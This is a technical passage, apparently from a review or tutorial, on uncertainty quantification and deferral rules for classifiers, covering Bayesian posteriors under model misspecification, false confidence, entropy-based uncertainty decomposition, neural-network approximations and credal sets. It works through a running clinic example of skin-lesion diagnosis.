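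These conditions can fail in ordinary settings. For example, if one diagnosis never occurs among images of a certain kind, the true θ is on the edge of its range. This version of the theorem also does not apply when the unknown is a curve rather than a list of numbers. David Freedman concluded that anyone who wants coverage probabilities in such problems must compute them separately. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) disputes this and shows how, under further conditions, credible regions for a curve can still yield confidence regions that are valid in large samples.

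A highest-density region is also the smallest region with posterior probability 1 − α, because swapping any label in it for one outside would lower its probability. This holds for each image, while the LAC sets of conformal prediction are smallest only on average. But the comparison uses the model's own probabilities. Under the borrowed prior, the region had one label, so only an empty region would have been smaller.

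### More data and a wrong model

A bad prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot repair a wrong likelihood (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). White, Bandy and Portone (2025) give a simple example in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*. They generate data from a sine curve plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their model describes the noise correctly but assumes a straight line, y = ax + b. They compute the posterior for a and b with 15, 50 and 250 data points and plot the 95% credible band for the line.

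The band's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of points, so it is about a quarter as wide at 250 points as at 15. Since no straight line can follow a sine curve, the band closes around a line that misses the peaks and troughs. A system that deferred whenever the band was wider than some limit could pass a case to a human at n = 15 and accept the same case at n = 250, even though the prediction was no better.

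Kleijn and van der Vaart worked out the theory behind this in 2012. When the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution, but its centre is the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the true to the modelled probabilities. The posterior's spread is also wrong as a measure of uncertainty about that closest value. Its variance is D⁻¹, where D is the curvature of the log-likelihood, whereas the variance of the estimate over repeated samples is D⁻¹VD⁻¹, where V is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope. The two variances agree when the model is right, because V then equals D.

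V and D can differ when the data include repeated photographs of the same patients. Suppose the clinic's hundred images are ten near-identical photographs of each of ten patients, and the model treats the images as independent. The posterior standard deviation for the share of harmless moles is 0.045. Across new samples of ten patients, the observed share would have a standard deviation of about 0.145, roughly three times as large.

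One repair is a generalised posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power w, often called the learning rate:

p_w(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ)^w.

Setting w below 1 gives the data less weight and usually widens the posterior. With w = 0.1, the hundred photographs count as ten. The diagnoses count as 7, 2.2 and 0.8 images instead of 70, 22 and 8, so the probability of a harmless mole returns to 8/13 and the model defers. This correction is right if the photographs are copies, but if they show a hundred different patients, it discards nine-tenths of the evidence and makes the model defer a case it could have decided.

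Someone therefore has to choose w. Jewson reviews several methods, including some that tune w until the regions reach their target coverage under repeated sampling. A single w rescales the spread by the same factor in every direction, so it cannot in general correct the spread for all parameters at once. It also doesn't change the line the posterior converges to. With w = 0.06, 250 points on the sine curve would give a band about as wide as 15 points did, but the band would keep narrowing as more points were added.

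Another repair replaces the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y | θ), with a different loss. The negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so one mislabelled image can shift the whole estimate. Losses that level off are less sensitive to such cases, but they lose some precision if the original model was right. Their scale also needs calibrating, because multiplying a loss by 10 makes the posterior much narrower without changing the best parameter value.

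White and colleagues favour a prediction-oriented posterior, which scores the mixture of predictions that a whole distribution over parameters produces. Ordinary Bayesian updating instead scores each parameter value separately by how well it fits the data. When no single value fits, a spread of values can predict the data better than the best one alone, so the prediction-oriented posterior can stay wide. It described the uncertainty better than the standard posterior in tests on a polynomial and on a simulation of a contaminant moving through porous ground. The method is computationally demanding because it has to estimate the density of the mixture, often from many runs of a slow model.

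### False confidence

In some problems, a posterior can mislead even when the likelihood is right. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) study the risk that two satellites collide in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. Operators estimate the distance between the satellites at closest approach from noisy tracking data, treat the estimate as the centre of a normal distribution, and compute the probability that the true distance is smaller than the satellites' combined radius, R.

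Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within a distance R of each other, and let S be the standard deviation of the uncertainty about their relative position, assumed equal in both directions. The computed collision probability is highest when the data put the satellites exactly on a collision course, and even then it is only 1 − exp(−R²/2S²). If S is ten times R, this is about 0.005, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of a miss, whatever the data show and even if the satellites are going to collide. Balch and colleagues explain that such ratios are usual because trajectory errors run to hundreds of metres and satellites measure only a few.

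Even a low threshold misses collisions when tracking is poor. A team at NASA treated collision probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. When S is 10 times R, this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions. At 20 times it catches 65%, and beyond about 34 times it catches none. A system that called an analyst only above the threshold would therefore never call one when tracking was worst.

The false confidence theorem generalises the example. For any true θ, any α and any probability p below 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ but to which the posterior gives probability of at least 1 − α in a share p or more of data sets. To see why, suppose the posterior density never exceeds M. A region around θ with volume α/M then has posterior probability of at most α, so everything outside it, which excludes θ, has probability of at least 1 − α. If the highest density varies from one data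 set to another, M can be chosen large enough to hold for a share p of them. The argument holds for any sample size, but it needs a bounded density, and *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) shows that it can fail for distributions that put positive probability on a single value.

Many statisticians have been unconcerned by the false confidence theorem, since almost any method will give a tiny region a low probability. Martin (2024) concedes in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that the theorem is in a sense obvious, and asks which hypotheses are affected in practice. In a fairly broad class of models, hypotheses that are linear in the parameters are not affected. False confidence does affect the hypothesis that θ lies outside a convex region when the true θ is on the region's boundary. In one of his examples, θ is a point in the plane at distance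 1 from the origin, and each coordinate of the measurement has a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the distance exceeds 1 is always above 0.6, although the distance is exactly 1. Errors in most directions move the measured point away from the origin, and the posterior then adds the same spread again around that point. Martin suspects that all non-linear hypotheses are affected to some degree. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) still treats the cause as an open question.

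The theorem is compatible with exact coverage over the prior. Liu and colleagues treat it as a case of a wrong prior, because a fixed truth amounts to a prior with all its mass on one point, which no spread-out prior can match. If the relative positions of satellites followed a flat prior, most pairs with such blurred data would miss each other and 99.5% would be a fair figure, but it does not help with a pair that is about to collide. The clinic's question is less exposed to this problem than a prediction that depends on its parameters in a complicated way, because "the share of harmless moles is above 0.65" is linear in θ.

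Recalibration can restore coverage for every fixed θ. Liu and colleagues start with an ordinary credible region. For each value of θ on its boundary, they find how often data simulated from that value would fit it as badly as the real data do. They use the largest of these frequencies as the region's corrected error level. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for every possible θ, and hence under every prior. In their simulations, the coverage of ordinary credible regions fell well short of the target in some small samples, while corrected regions met it in nearly all conditions.

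The correction requires searching over the boundary and running new simulations at each step, and a clinic that wants 90% coverage may end up with a larger region. It also relies on the likelihood being correct. In the example of a straight line fitted to data from a sine curve, every simulated data set would come from a straight line, so the correction would not detect that the model is wrong.

### Splitting uncertainty by entropy

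A posterior contains many candidate models, and the amount by which they disagree can help to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The usual method relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is measured in bits, with 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the candidate models' predictions, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the right model were known. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. It equals the mutual information between the label and θ, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning θ.

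If one of two equally weighted models gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both models give 0.5 and 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

With ten similar cases, the total uncertainty for the clinic's image is 1.33 bits, of which 1.23 are aleatoric and 0.10 epistemic. With a hundred, it is 1.16 bits, of which only 0.014 are epistemic. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) proves that under Bernstein–von Mises conditions the mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n. For the clinic's three shares, the paper's formula reduces to about 1.44/n bits, which is already close to the exact value at n = 100.

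Jain and Bates explain that high epistemic uncertainty suggests more training data of this kind would improve the model, while high aleatoric uncertainty means richer information about the case is needed. The clinic could send an image with high epistemic uncertainty to a dermatologist and add the confirmed diagnosis to its training data. If the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, a dermatologist who sees the same photograph may do no better than the model, so a biopsy or a sharper picture is more useful.

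Neither part should replace the expected loss in deciding whether to act now. Both pairs of models above give the best label a 0.5 chance of error, so Chow's rule defers in both cases. A rule based only on the epistemic part would accept the second pair. Total entropy is also an imperfect substitute. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 have an entropy of 1.18 bits, while 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have 1 bit. An entropy threshold between these values would defer the first case, which has a 0.30 chance of error, and accept the second, which has a 0.50 chance.

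The label "epistemic" can also mislead, because high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more data only if the new data are relevant to the input in question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all training inputs come from one region and a hidden coin toss determines the labels in another. For an input in the second region, the mutual information stays at 1 bit however many training cases come from the first, but a single labelled case from the second reduces it to zero. Similarly, if photographs of moles contain no information about burns, adding more of them cannot reduce the clinic model's uncertainty about a burn, but a few labelled photographs of burns might.

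*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism of mutual information, that it is not highest under complete ignorance, and uses variances instead. For each label, the total variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the models, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of p between them, which is the epistemic part. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, these are 0.09 and 0.16, for a total of 0.25.

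### Neural networks

An image classifier has millions of weights, so nobody can compute its exact posterior. Laplace approximations, dropout and ensembles each replace the posterior with something easier to compute and average the predictions of several versions of the network.

A Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and treats its weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a spread that depends on the curvature of the training loss there. This needs no retraining, but *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that the Hessian matrix, which holds a second derivative for every pair of weights, is difficult to compute. A network with 4 million weights would need 16 trillion entries, so users simplify the matrix heavily. The approximation also covers only weights near one trained solution.

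Averaging over the weights makes predictions less extreme. Suppose a two-label network gives "harmless" a probability of 0.70, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the average probability is about 0.67. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.63, and the clinic would defer. The spread affects the decision because probability is a curved function of the log-odds, so more uncertainty here lowers the average probability. Sadatsafavi and Riley tested this kind of averaging in regression models for clinical risk. In small and medium-sized samples, it improved decisions by about as much as a noticeably larger sample would have.

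Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting by switching off random units during training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on for new inputs, running each input through the network many times and averaging the results. Under certain conditions, this approximates a posterior in which each unit is either on or off. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) records the objection that a real posterior depends on the training data but the dropout rate does not, so it stays the same however much data is added.

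A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage* (2025) describes it as approximating the posterior with a handful of single points. The method has no explicit prior, so it was long unclear why disagreement among the networks should resemble epistemic uncertainty.

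Jain and Bates offer an explanation based on the bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the training data at random and retrains the model. They prove that for a correct, well-behaved model, the disagreement among the retrained models approaches the true mutual information as the data grow. This disagreement comes from both the changes in the data and the randomness of training. A deep ensemble captures only the randomness of training, but that was the larger source in their experiments with neural networks.

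Young reaches a less favourable conclusion from two other settings. When training leads every network to the same prediction, the disagreement falls to zero even if epistemic uncertainty remains. When each network fits its training data exactly, the variance between networks is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, so doubling that scale, which the programmer chooses, quadruples the apparent uncertainty. According to both papers, an ensemble measures the randomness of training. Jain and Bates's experiments support using that measure as a substitute for epistemic uncertainty for a mole like those in the training data, but for a burn, low disagreement is weak evidence that the prediction is safe.

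With small ensembles, the entropy formula can also count most of the uncertainty as aleatoric when only one network has any doubt. Suppose four of five networks are certain of one label, and the fifth gives another label a probability of 0.1. The total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 count as aleatoric and only 0.05 as epistemic. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, map the combinations of the two parts that a finite ensemble can produce. With N networks, the parts constrain each other whenever the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, and the aleatoric part is always the larger one among very confident predictions.

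Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their cases fall into this range. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and the aleatoric part often detected images from classes absent in training better than the epistemic part did. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share but did not clearly separate the two measures. A threshold on the epistemic part that worked for one network may therefore defer too few cases when a larger one replaces it.

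None of these approximations guarantees exact coverage averaged over the prior, because the proof requires regions whose true posterior probability is 1 − α. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't guarantee coverage for a large network either, because swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so no single set of weights is best, and because the weights often outnumber the training images. The theorem does apply to a correctly specified logistic regression with few predictors and plenty of data, where a Laplace approximation has approximately the right coverage. For a large network, the region is still the smallest that reaches 1 − α under the network's own averaged probabilities. The clinic can measure the region's coverage on held-out diagnoses, or use the averaged probabilities as a conformal score, which restores the conformal guarantee.

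## Sets of probability distributions

With ten similar images, the model defers if the clinic's default prior is uniform and acts if it is the Jeffreys prior. A credal set lets the clinic compare the decisions under many priors without picking one. Because the set is convex, it includes every weighted average of its members.

### Ignorance and indifference

Isaac Levi in the 1970s and Peter Walley in a 1991 book argued that a single distribution cannot represent a lack of knowledge. Suppose one person has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair, while another knows nothing about it. Both would give heads a probability of 0.5, the first because of the evidence and the second because nothing favours either side. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes a related problem. The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, so low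 confidence in one forces high confidence in the other, but someone with little information might reasonably have little confidence in either.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. Both are about 0.5 for heads on the well-tested coin, but they can be 0 and 1 for the unknown coin. Walley interpreted them as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. Standard probability theory requires the two prices to be equal, whereas Walley allowed a gap in which the person neither buys nor sells.

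### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996, Walley proposed fixing only the total weight, s, of the imaginary images that a Dirichlet prior adds to the records, and allowing every possible division of that weight among the labels. If n images include n_j with label j, and the prior assigns a share t_j of its weight to that label, the posterior predictive probability is

P(j) = (n_j + s·t_j) / (n + s).

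As t_j runs from 0 to 1, this probability runs from n_j/(n + s) to (n_j + s)/(n + s). With the common choice s = 2, the clinic's records give these ranges:

| | Ten similar images | A hundred similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 7/12 to 9/12 (0.583 to 0.750) | 70/102 to 72/102 (0.686 to 0.706) |
| Melanoma | 2/12 to 4/12 (0.167 to 0.333) | 22/102 to 24/102 (0.216 to 0.235) |
| Other | 1/12 to 3/12 (0.083 to 0.250) | 8/102 to 10/102 (0.078 to 0.098) |
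| Expected loss of "harmless mole" | 0.250 to 0.417 | 0.294 to 0.314 |

With ten images, the expected loss from acting is above the loss from deferring, d = 0.35, under some priors in the set and below it under others. With a hundred images, it is below 0.35 under every prior in the set, so the model should act. If 70% of the images show harmless moles, more than 26 images are enough to bring the expected loss below 0.35 under every prior.

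Just ten images are enough to determine which label is best. Even if both imaginary images are melanomas, "harmless mole" has a probability of 7/12, against 4/12 for "melanoma". The choice of prior therefore affects only whether to defer. With other losses, it might not affect that either. For example, if a missed melanoma had a loss of 5, every label would have an expected loss of at least 0.667 under every distribution, so the model should defer.

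### Choosing with a range of expected losses

Under a credal set, each label has a range of expected losses, and there are several ways to compare these ranges. The clinic can choose one of the three labels or defer, and deferring always has a loss of 0.35.

- Interval dominance discards an option if its lowest expected loss is above the highest expected loss of another option.
- Maximality, Walley's rule, discards an option if another one has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set.
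- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, keeps an option only if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set.
- Γ-maximin chooses the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. The Greek letter gamma stands for the set of distributions.

With ten images, the first three rules discard "melanoma" and "other" but keep "harmless mole" and deferral. Γ-maximin defers, because 0.35 is less than 0.417. With a hundred images, all four rules select "harmless mole". When all errors have a loss of 1, Γ-maximin is Chow's rule with a lower probability in place of p. The model then defers if every label's lower probability is below 1 − d.

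The first three rules can also disagree. Suppose one network assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "harmless mole", 0.45 to "melanoma" and 0 to "other", a second assigns 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the credal set contains all weighted averages of the two. The ranges for "harmless mole" (0.40 to 0.55) and "melanoma" (0.30 to 0.45) overlap, so interval dominance keeps both labels. Maximality discards "melanoma" because "harmless mole" is 0.10 more probable under every distribution in the set.

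Maximality can keep deferral as an option when E-admissibility rules it out. Suppose there are two labels, each with a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and deferral has a loss d of 0.52. Under any single distribution, the better label has an expected loss of at most 0.5, so deferral is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. But each label's expected loss can reach 0.6, so neither label beats deferral under every distribution. Maximality therefore keeps deferral, and Γ-maximin selects it. If the model could choose a label by tossing a fair coin, its expected loss would be 0.5 under every distribution, and Γ-maximin would select the coin toss instead.

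So far, deferral has been an option with its own loss, d. Another approach compares only the labels and defers whenever more than one remains. It needs no value for d, which helps if nobody can estimate the cost of an expert's time. However, with ten images the clinic's model would act, because only "harmless mole" remains, even though the chance of error could be as high as 0.417.

This approach also overlooks aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the clinic had 1,000 similar images, of which 400 showed harmless moles, 350 melanomas and 250 something else. "Harmless mole" would have a probability of at least 400/1,002 and "melanoma" at most 352/1,002. The model would report a harmless mole and be wrong in about 60% of such cases. Including deferral among the options avoids this. If the model then defers whenever maximality keeps deferral, it accepts the same cases as it would under Γ-maximin, apart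 from exact ties.

### Imprecise highest density regions

The imprecise highest density region is the smallest region to which every distribution in a credal set gives probability at least 1 − α. With ten images, harmless mole and melanoma have a combined lower probability of 9/12, or 0.75, so the 90% region includes all three labels. With a hundred images, it rises to 92/102, or 0.902, and the region includes only those two labels. The Bayesian 90% regions under the uniform prior contain the same labels. At the 80% level with ten images, however, the Bayesian region has two labels and the imprecise region has three.

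If the credal set contains the true distribution for an image, the region contains the correct diagnosis for that image with probability at least 1 − α, not just on average over cases. Otherwise, there is no guarantee.

The imprecise Dirichlet model often fails this condition. If the true share of harmless moles is 0.70, the range from ten random images contains it only about half the time, and the range from a hundred images only 17% of the time. The width of the range measures how much the choice of prior matters, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images. Sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the true share falls outside the range more often as n grows. The region itself may still perform well, because the true share is usually not far outside the range.

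An example in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) shows why adding the lower probabilities of individual labels is not a reliable way to calculate the size of a region. Three distributions over five labels each give the first three labels a combined probability of at least 0.90. The lower probabilities of those three labels add up to only 0.73, because no single distribution gives all three their lowest values. The lower probabilities of all five labels add up to only 0.75, so adding labels one by one in this way would never reach 0.90.

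Caprio and colleagues also tested regions with a 95% target on image collections. On handwritten digits, credal sets from three networks gave regions averaging 1.4 to 2.3 labels, depending on the network design. The regions averaged 5 to 7 labels on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects, and 73 to 99 labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, although Caprio and colleagues call the regions compact. With one of these designs on CIFAR-100, a single network's region averaged 35 labels and contained the correct one 94.6% of the time. Using three networks raised that coverage to 100% by expanding the average region to 99 of the 100 labels.

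A variant that needs less computation starts with one predicted distribution. It allows each probability to grow by any factor from 1 to 1 + w, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On CIFAR-100, its regions averaged 36 to 62 labels, but with two of the four network designs they contained the correct label only 84% and 90% of the time. The choice of w helps explain this low coverage, because Caprio and colleagues pick the value at which the imprecise region matches the actual probability of the single distribution's ordinary 95% region. Apart from exact ties, the two regions then contain the same labels, so the imprecision adds no protection against a wrong prediction.

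### Building credal sets for classifiers

The naive credal classifier, which Marco Zaffalon developed around 2000, applies the imprecise Dirichlet model to recorded features, such as whether a mole has an irregular border. For each label, an ordinary naive Bayes classifier multiplies the label's share of the data by the share of that label's cases that have each observed feature. This treats the features as independent once the label is known. The credal version replaces these shares with ranges and returns every label retained under maximality.

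When several networks classify a photograph, a simple credal set contains all weighted averages of their predictions. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lower probability of any event is then the smallest probability that any one network gives it, so there is no need to search the rest of the set. Some methods instead record the lowest and highest probability of each label and keep every distribution within those limits. This larger set can lose information. In the example with two networks, it includes the distribution 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, which makes melanoma more probable than a harmless mole, although both networks give the mole the higher probability.

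Another approach begins with several priors. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2024) choose a few priors for a network's weights and a few likelihoods for the data, compute a posterior for each pair, and take all weighted averages of the resulting predictions. A weighted average of two priors gives a weighted average of their posteriors, so a few calculations represent infinitely many priors. The paper reports better results than an ensemble of Bayesian networks in predicting the motion of vehicles and in controlling an artificial pancreas. However, three priors and three likelihoods require nine posteriors, and for a neural network each posterior is only an approximation.

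A model's relative likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data, divided by the probability that the best-fitting model gives to them. Calculating it requires no prior. The credal set contains the predictions of all models whose relative likelihood is at least a cut-off c. For example, if a fair coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. The credal set would therefore include the true value with a cut-off of 0.8 but not with one of 0.9.

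Wilks' theorem links the cut-off to a confidence level. Under regularity conditions, −2 times the logarithm of the true model's relative likelihood approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per unknown parameter as the data grow. For a single unknown share, a cut-off of 0.26 therefore gives a range that contains the truth in about 90% of large samples. Large networks do not meet the conditions of either Wilks' theorem or the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

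There are too many networks with a relative likelihood above a given cut-off to list them all, so in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble and stop each network at a different relative likelihood between the cut-off and 1. Networks trained in the usual way tend to make similar predictions, so they start each network almost certain of one label and vary that label across the ensemble.

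They tested the method on data that many people had labelled, including sentence pairs with 100 annotations each, and treated the spread of human answers as the true distribution. Lower cut-offs gave wider credal sets that contained this distribution more often, but higher cut-offs were better for detecting unfamiliar images. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also given photographs of house numbers, the house number had the higher uncertainty in 95% of random pairs of one image from each set with a cut-off of 1, but in only 58% with a cut-off of 0.2. The best cut-off for a clinic therefore depends on whether it mainly wants accurate ranges for moles or a warning when an image shows something unfamiliar, such as a burn.

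### A credal method for avoiding the worst losses

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build a credal set from similar past cases, much like the clinic's records. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a new image, the method gives nearby training images a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close their embeddings are, and adds up the weights for each label. It treats these sums as counts, such as 7, 2 and 1, and keeps every distribution p that satisfies

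KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/c) / e,

where p̂ contains the labels' shares of the total count e, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and c is again the cut-off for relative likelihood. The software then takes each label's lowest and highest probability among these distributions. A burn would have few close neighbours among photographs of moles, so e would be small and the ranges wide.

The decision rule aims to reduce conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 10%. It counts only the amount by which a loss exceeds a threshold v. For each option, it finds the highest expected excess under any distribution in the credal set, then chooses the option for which this value is lowest. If v is 0, the rule is Γ-maximin. The rule uses the value of v that gives the lowest conditional value-at-risk on held-out data.

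A simulated triage problem shows how the two parts work together. The model sends each patient home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care, with these costs:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Some sepsis patients look almost healthy, and others have unusual features that appear in the training data almost only among healthy people. A standard network that minimized expected cost had a mean cost of 1.63 and an average cost of 10.2 among the worst outcomes. The credal method lowered the average among the worst outcomes to 6.7 but raised the mean cost to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to a single network's probabilities or to an ensemble's credal sets also reduced the worst costs, but in both cases the rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at about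 three times the mean cost.

These results came from training data with only 6 of the unusual sepsis patients. As that number rose from 0 to 120, the average of the credal method's worst 10% of costs stayed between 6.4 and 6.9. With 30 such patients, the ensemble with the same rule did slightly better than the credal method, at 6.36 against 6.49, and the standard network improved to 7.4. The credal method's advantage was therefore largest when relevant data were scarce, the situation Löhr and colleagues designed the simulation to represent.

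On real images, the method's credal sets grew as image quality got worse, while those of rival methods grew only slightly. On damaged tissue images, the average of the full method's worst losses was equal to or lower than that of its rivals. Its mean loss was lower than theirs when the damage was severe and slightly higher when it was mild. In another test, networks trained on blood cell images also received retina images. In random pairs of one blood cell image and one retina image, the retina image had the higher uncertainty 99.5% of the time under the new method, but at most 34% of the time under the six alternatives, which is worse than chance. The method needs only one trained network, so training took about a tenth as long as it did for the ensembles.

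The last test was a driving simulation in which a short route had a 27% chance of a crash and a longer one was safe. The credal method always took the safe route. The version that relied on a single estimate took the short route as long as its data contained no crashes, because it estimated the crash probability as zero. After one safe trip through a hazard cell, the credal method's upper probability of a crash there was still 0.85. It fell to 0.21 after eight safe trips and 0.09 after twenty. Caution reduced the average reward, which was 14 on the safe route and 20.4 on the short one. On a larger map, the difference was proportionally smaller, with rewards of 164 and 169.4.

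None of these tests included deferral to a human, although intensive care was a similar option in being costly but safe. The method also has no formal guarantee, and Löhr and colleagues leave open whether it could have one like conformal prediction's.

### Measuring the uncertainty in a set

A single number for the epistemic uncertainty in a credal set can help a clinic decide which images to label next. One such number is the entropy difference, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. For the imprecise Dirichlet model, it falls from 0.36 bits with ten images to 0.06 with a hundred. But sets of the same width can have very different values. With two labels, the difference is 0.03 bits when the probability of one label ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, but 0.72 bits when it ranges from 0.8 to 1. González-García and colleagues note that the highest entropy has no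 closed formula, so software has to search for it for each prediction.

The generalised Hartley measure depends on how many labels the evidence fails to separate:

GH = Σ m(A) log₂|A|, where m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| P̲(B).

The first sum runs over all non-empty sets of labels A, and the second over all subsets B of A. P̲ is the lower probability and |A| is the number of labels in A. In the clinic's case, m(A) is the weight of evidence that supports the set A without favouring any label in it. Each of the ten real images supports one label, while the two imaginary images support only the full set of three. The measure is therefore (2/12) × log₂ 3, or 0.26 bits, and it falls to 0.03 bits with a hundred images. In general, the calculation covers every non-empty set of labels, of which there are 127 with seven labels and more than 10³⁰ with 100.

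The set's volume seems a more direct measure, but it is hard to compute and interpret when there are many labels. It can also be zero when networks disagree strongly. With three labels, for example, the weighted averages of two networks' predictions form a line segment, which has no area however long it is.

González-García and colleagues instead propose measuring epistemic uncertainty as half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With it, both two-label sets above have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.1. For total uncertainty, they find, for each label, the greatest distance from any distribution in the set to complete certainty about that label, then take the smallest of these distances. With total variation, total uncertainty is 1 minus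 the highest lower probability of any label, or 0.417 for ten images. Deferring when total uncertainty exceeds d is therefore the same as using Γ-maximin with equal losses for all errors.

An unsuitable measure can make a deferral rule useless. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin's classifier abstains when an upper bound on the highest entropy is too close to the maximum possible entropy, which is log₂ K for K labels. The bound is the largest entropy of any network's prediction plus log₂ of the number of networks. They note that this bound always reaches the maximum if there are at least as many networks as labels. A clinic using three networks to choose among three diagnoses would defer every image.

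### How wide should the set be?

The most serious objection to credal sets is that their width depends on a number that someone has to choose. The table shows the range for "harmless mole" under three choices, with the Γ-maximin decision at d = 0.35:

| Credal set | Ten images | A hundred images |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.583 to 0.750, defer | 0.686 to 0.706, act |
| Relative likelihood, c = 0.26 | 0.443 to 0.891, defer | 0.622 to 0.771, defer |
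| Relative likelihood, c = 0.95 | 0.652 to 0.745, act | 0.685 to 0.715, act |

Löhr and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.95 in their triage test and most of their image tests. For a single unknown share, Wilks' theorem gives this cut-off a confidence level of only about 25%, not 95%. With a cut-off of 0.95, the model acts after ten images, but with a cut-off of 0.26 it still defers after a hundred. The imprecise Dirichlet model is less sensitive here to the choice of s. With a hundred images, the model acts for any s up to about 7.7, but with ten it acts only if s is below about 0.8. A clinic can report these limits, but it still has to decide when the model should defer.

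Another objection is that credal sets can be too wide to be useful, like the regions with 99 of 100 labels. To judge whether a less extreme set is worth giving to a user, researchers can use utility-discounted accuracy. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, use a common version in which an answer with m labels scores

(k + (1 − k)/m) / m

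if it contains the correct label, and 0 otherwise. The number k represents the user's tolerance for imprecise answers. A correct single label always scores 1, and a correct pair scores (k + 1)/4. If k is 1, the pair scores 0.5, which is also the average score for guessing between its two labels. A user who would rather have an honest pair than a guess needs a higher k.

For the clinic's image, the raw probabilities are 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08. If a correct pair scores 0.65, the pair {harmless mole, melanoma} has an expected score of 0.92 × 0.65, or 0.60, so the single label is better. If a correct pair scores 0.80, the pair's expected score is 0.74 and the pair is better.

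Lopes de Souza and colleagues find k by showing a user a few cases where a precise classifier and a cautious one give different answers, and asking which classifier the user prefers. Suppose the precise one is right 80% of the time, while the cautious one gives a correct single label 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time. The two have equal scores when k is 2, so a preference for the cautious classifier means k is above 2. Each reply roughly halves the remaining range for k. In simulations on six datasets, each question needed between 4 and 12 example cases, but the method has not been tried with real users. The score treats all labels alike, so it gives no extra credit for including melanoma in a doubtful case.

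A Bayesian might object that the clinic could put a prior over the distributions in the credal set and average them into one, for which Chow's rule gives a definite answer. With ten images and s = 2, the model acts if harmless moles make up at least 40% of the two imaginary images on average. A prior that treats the three labels alike puts that share at one third, so the expected loss is 0.361 and the model defers.

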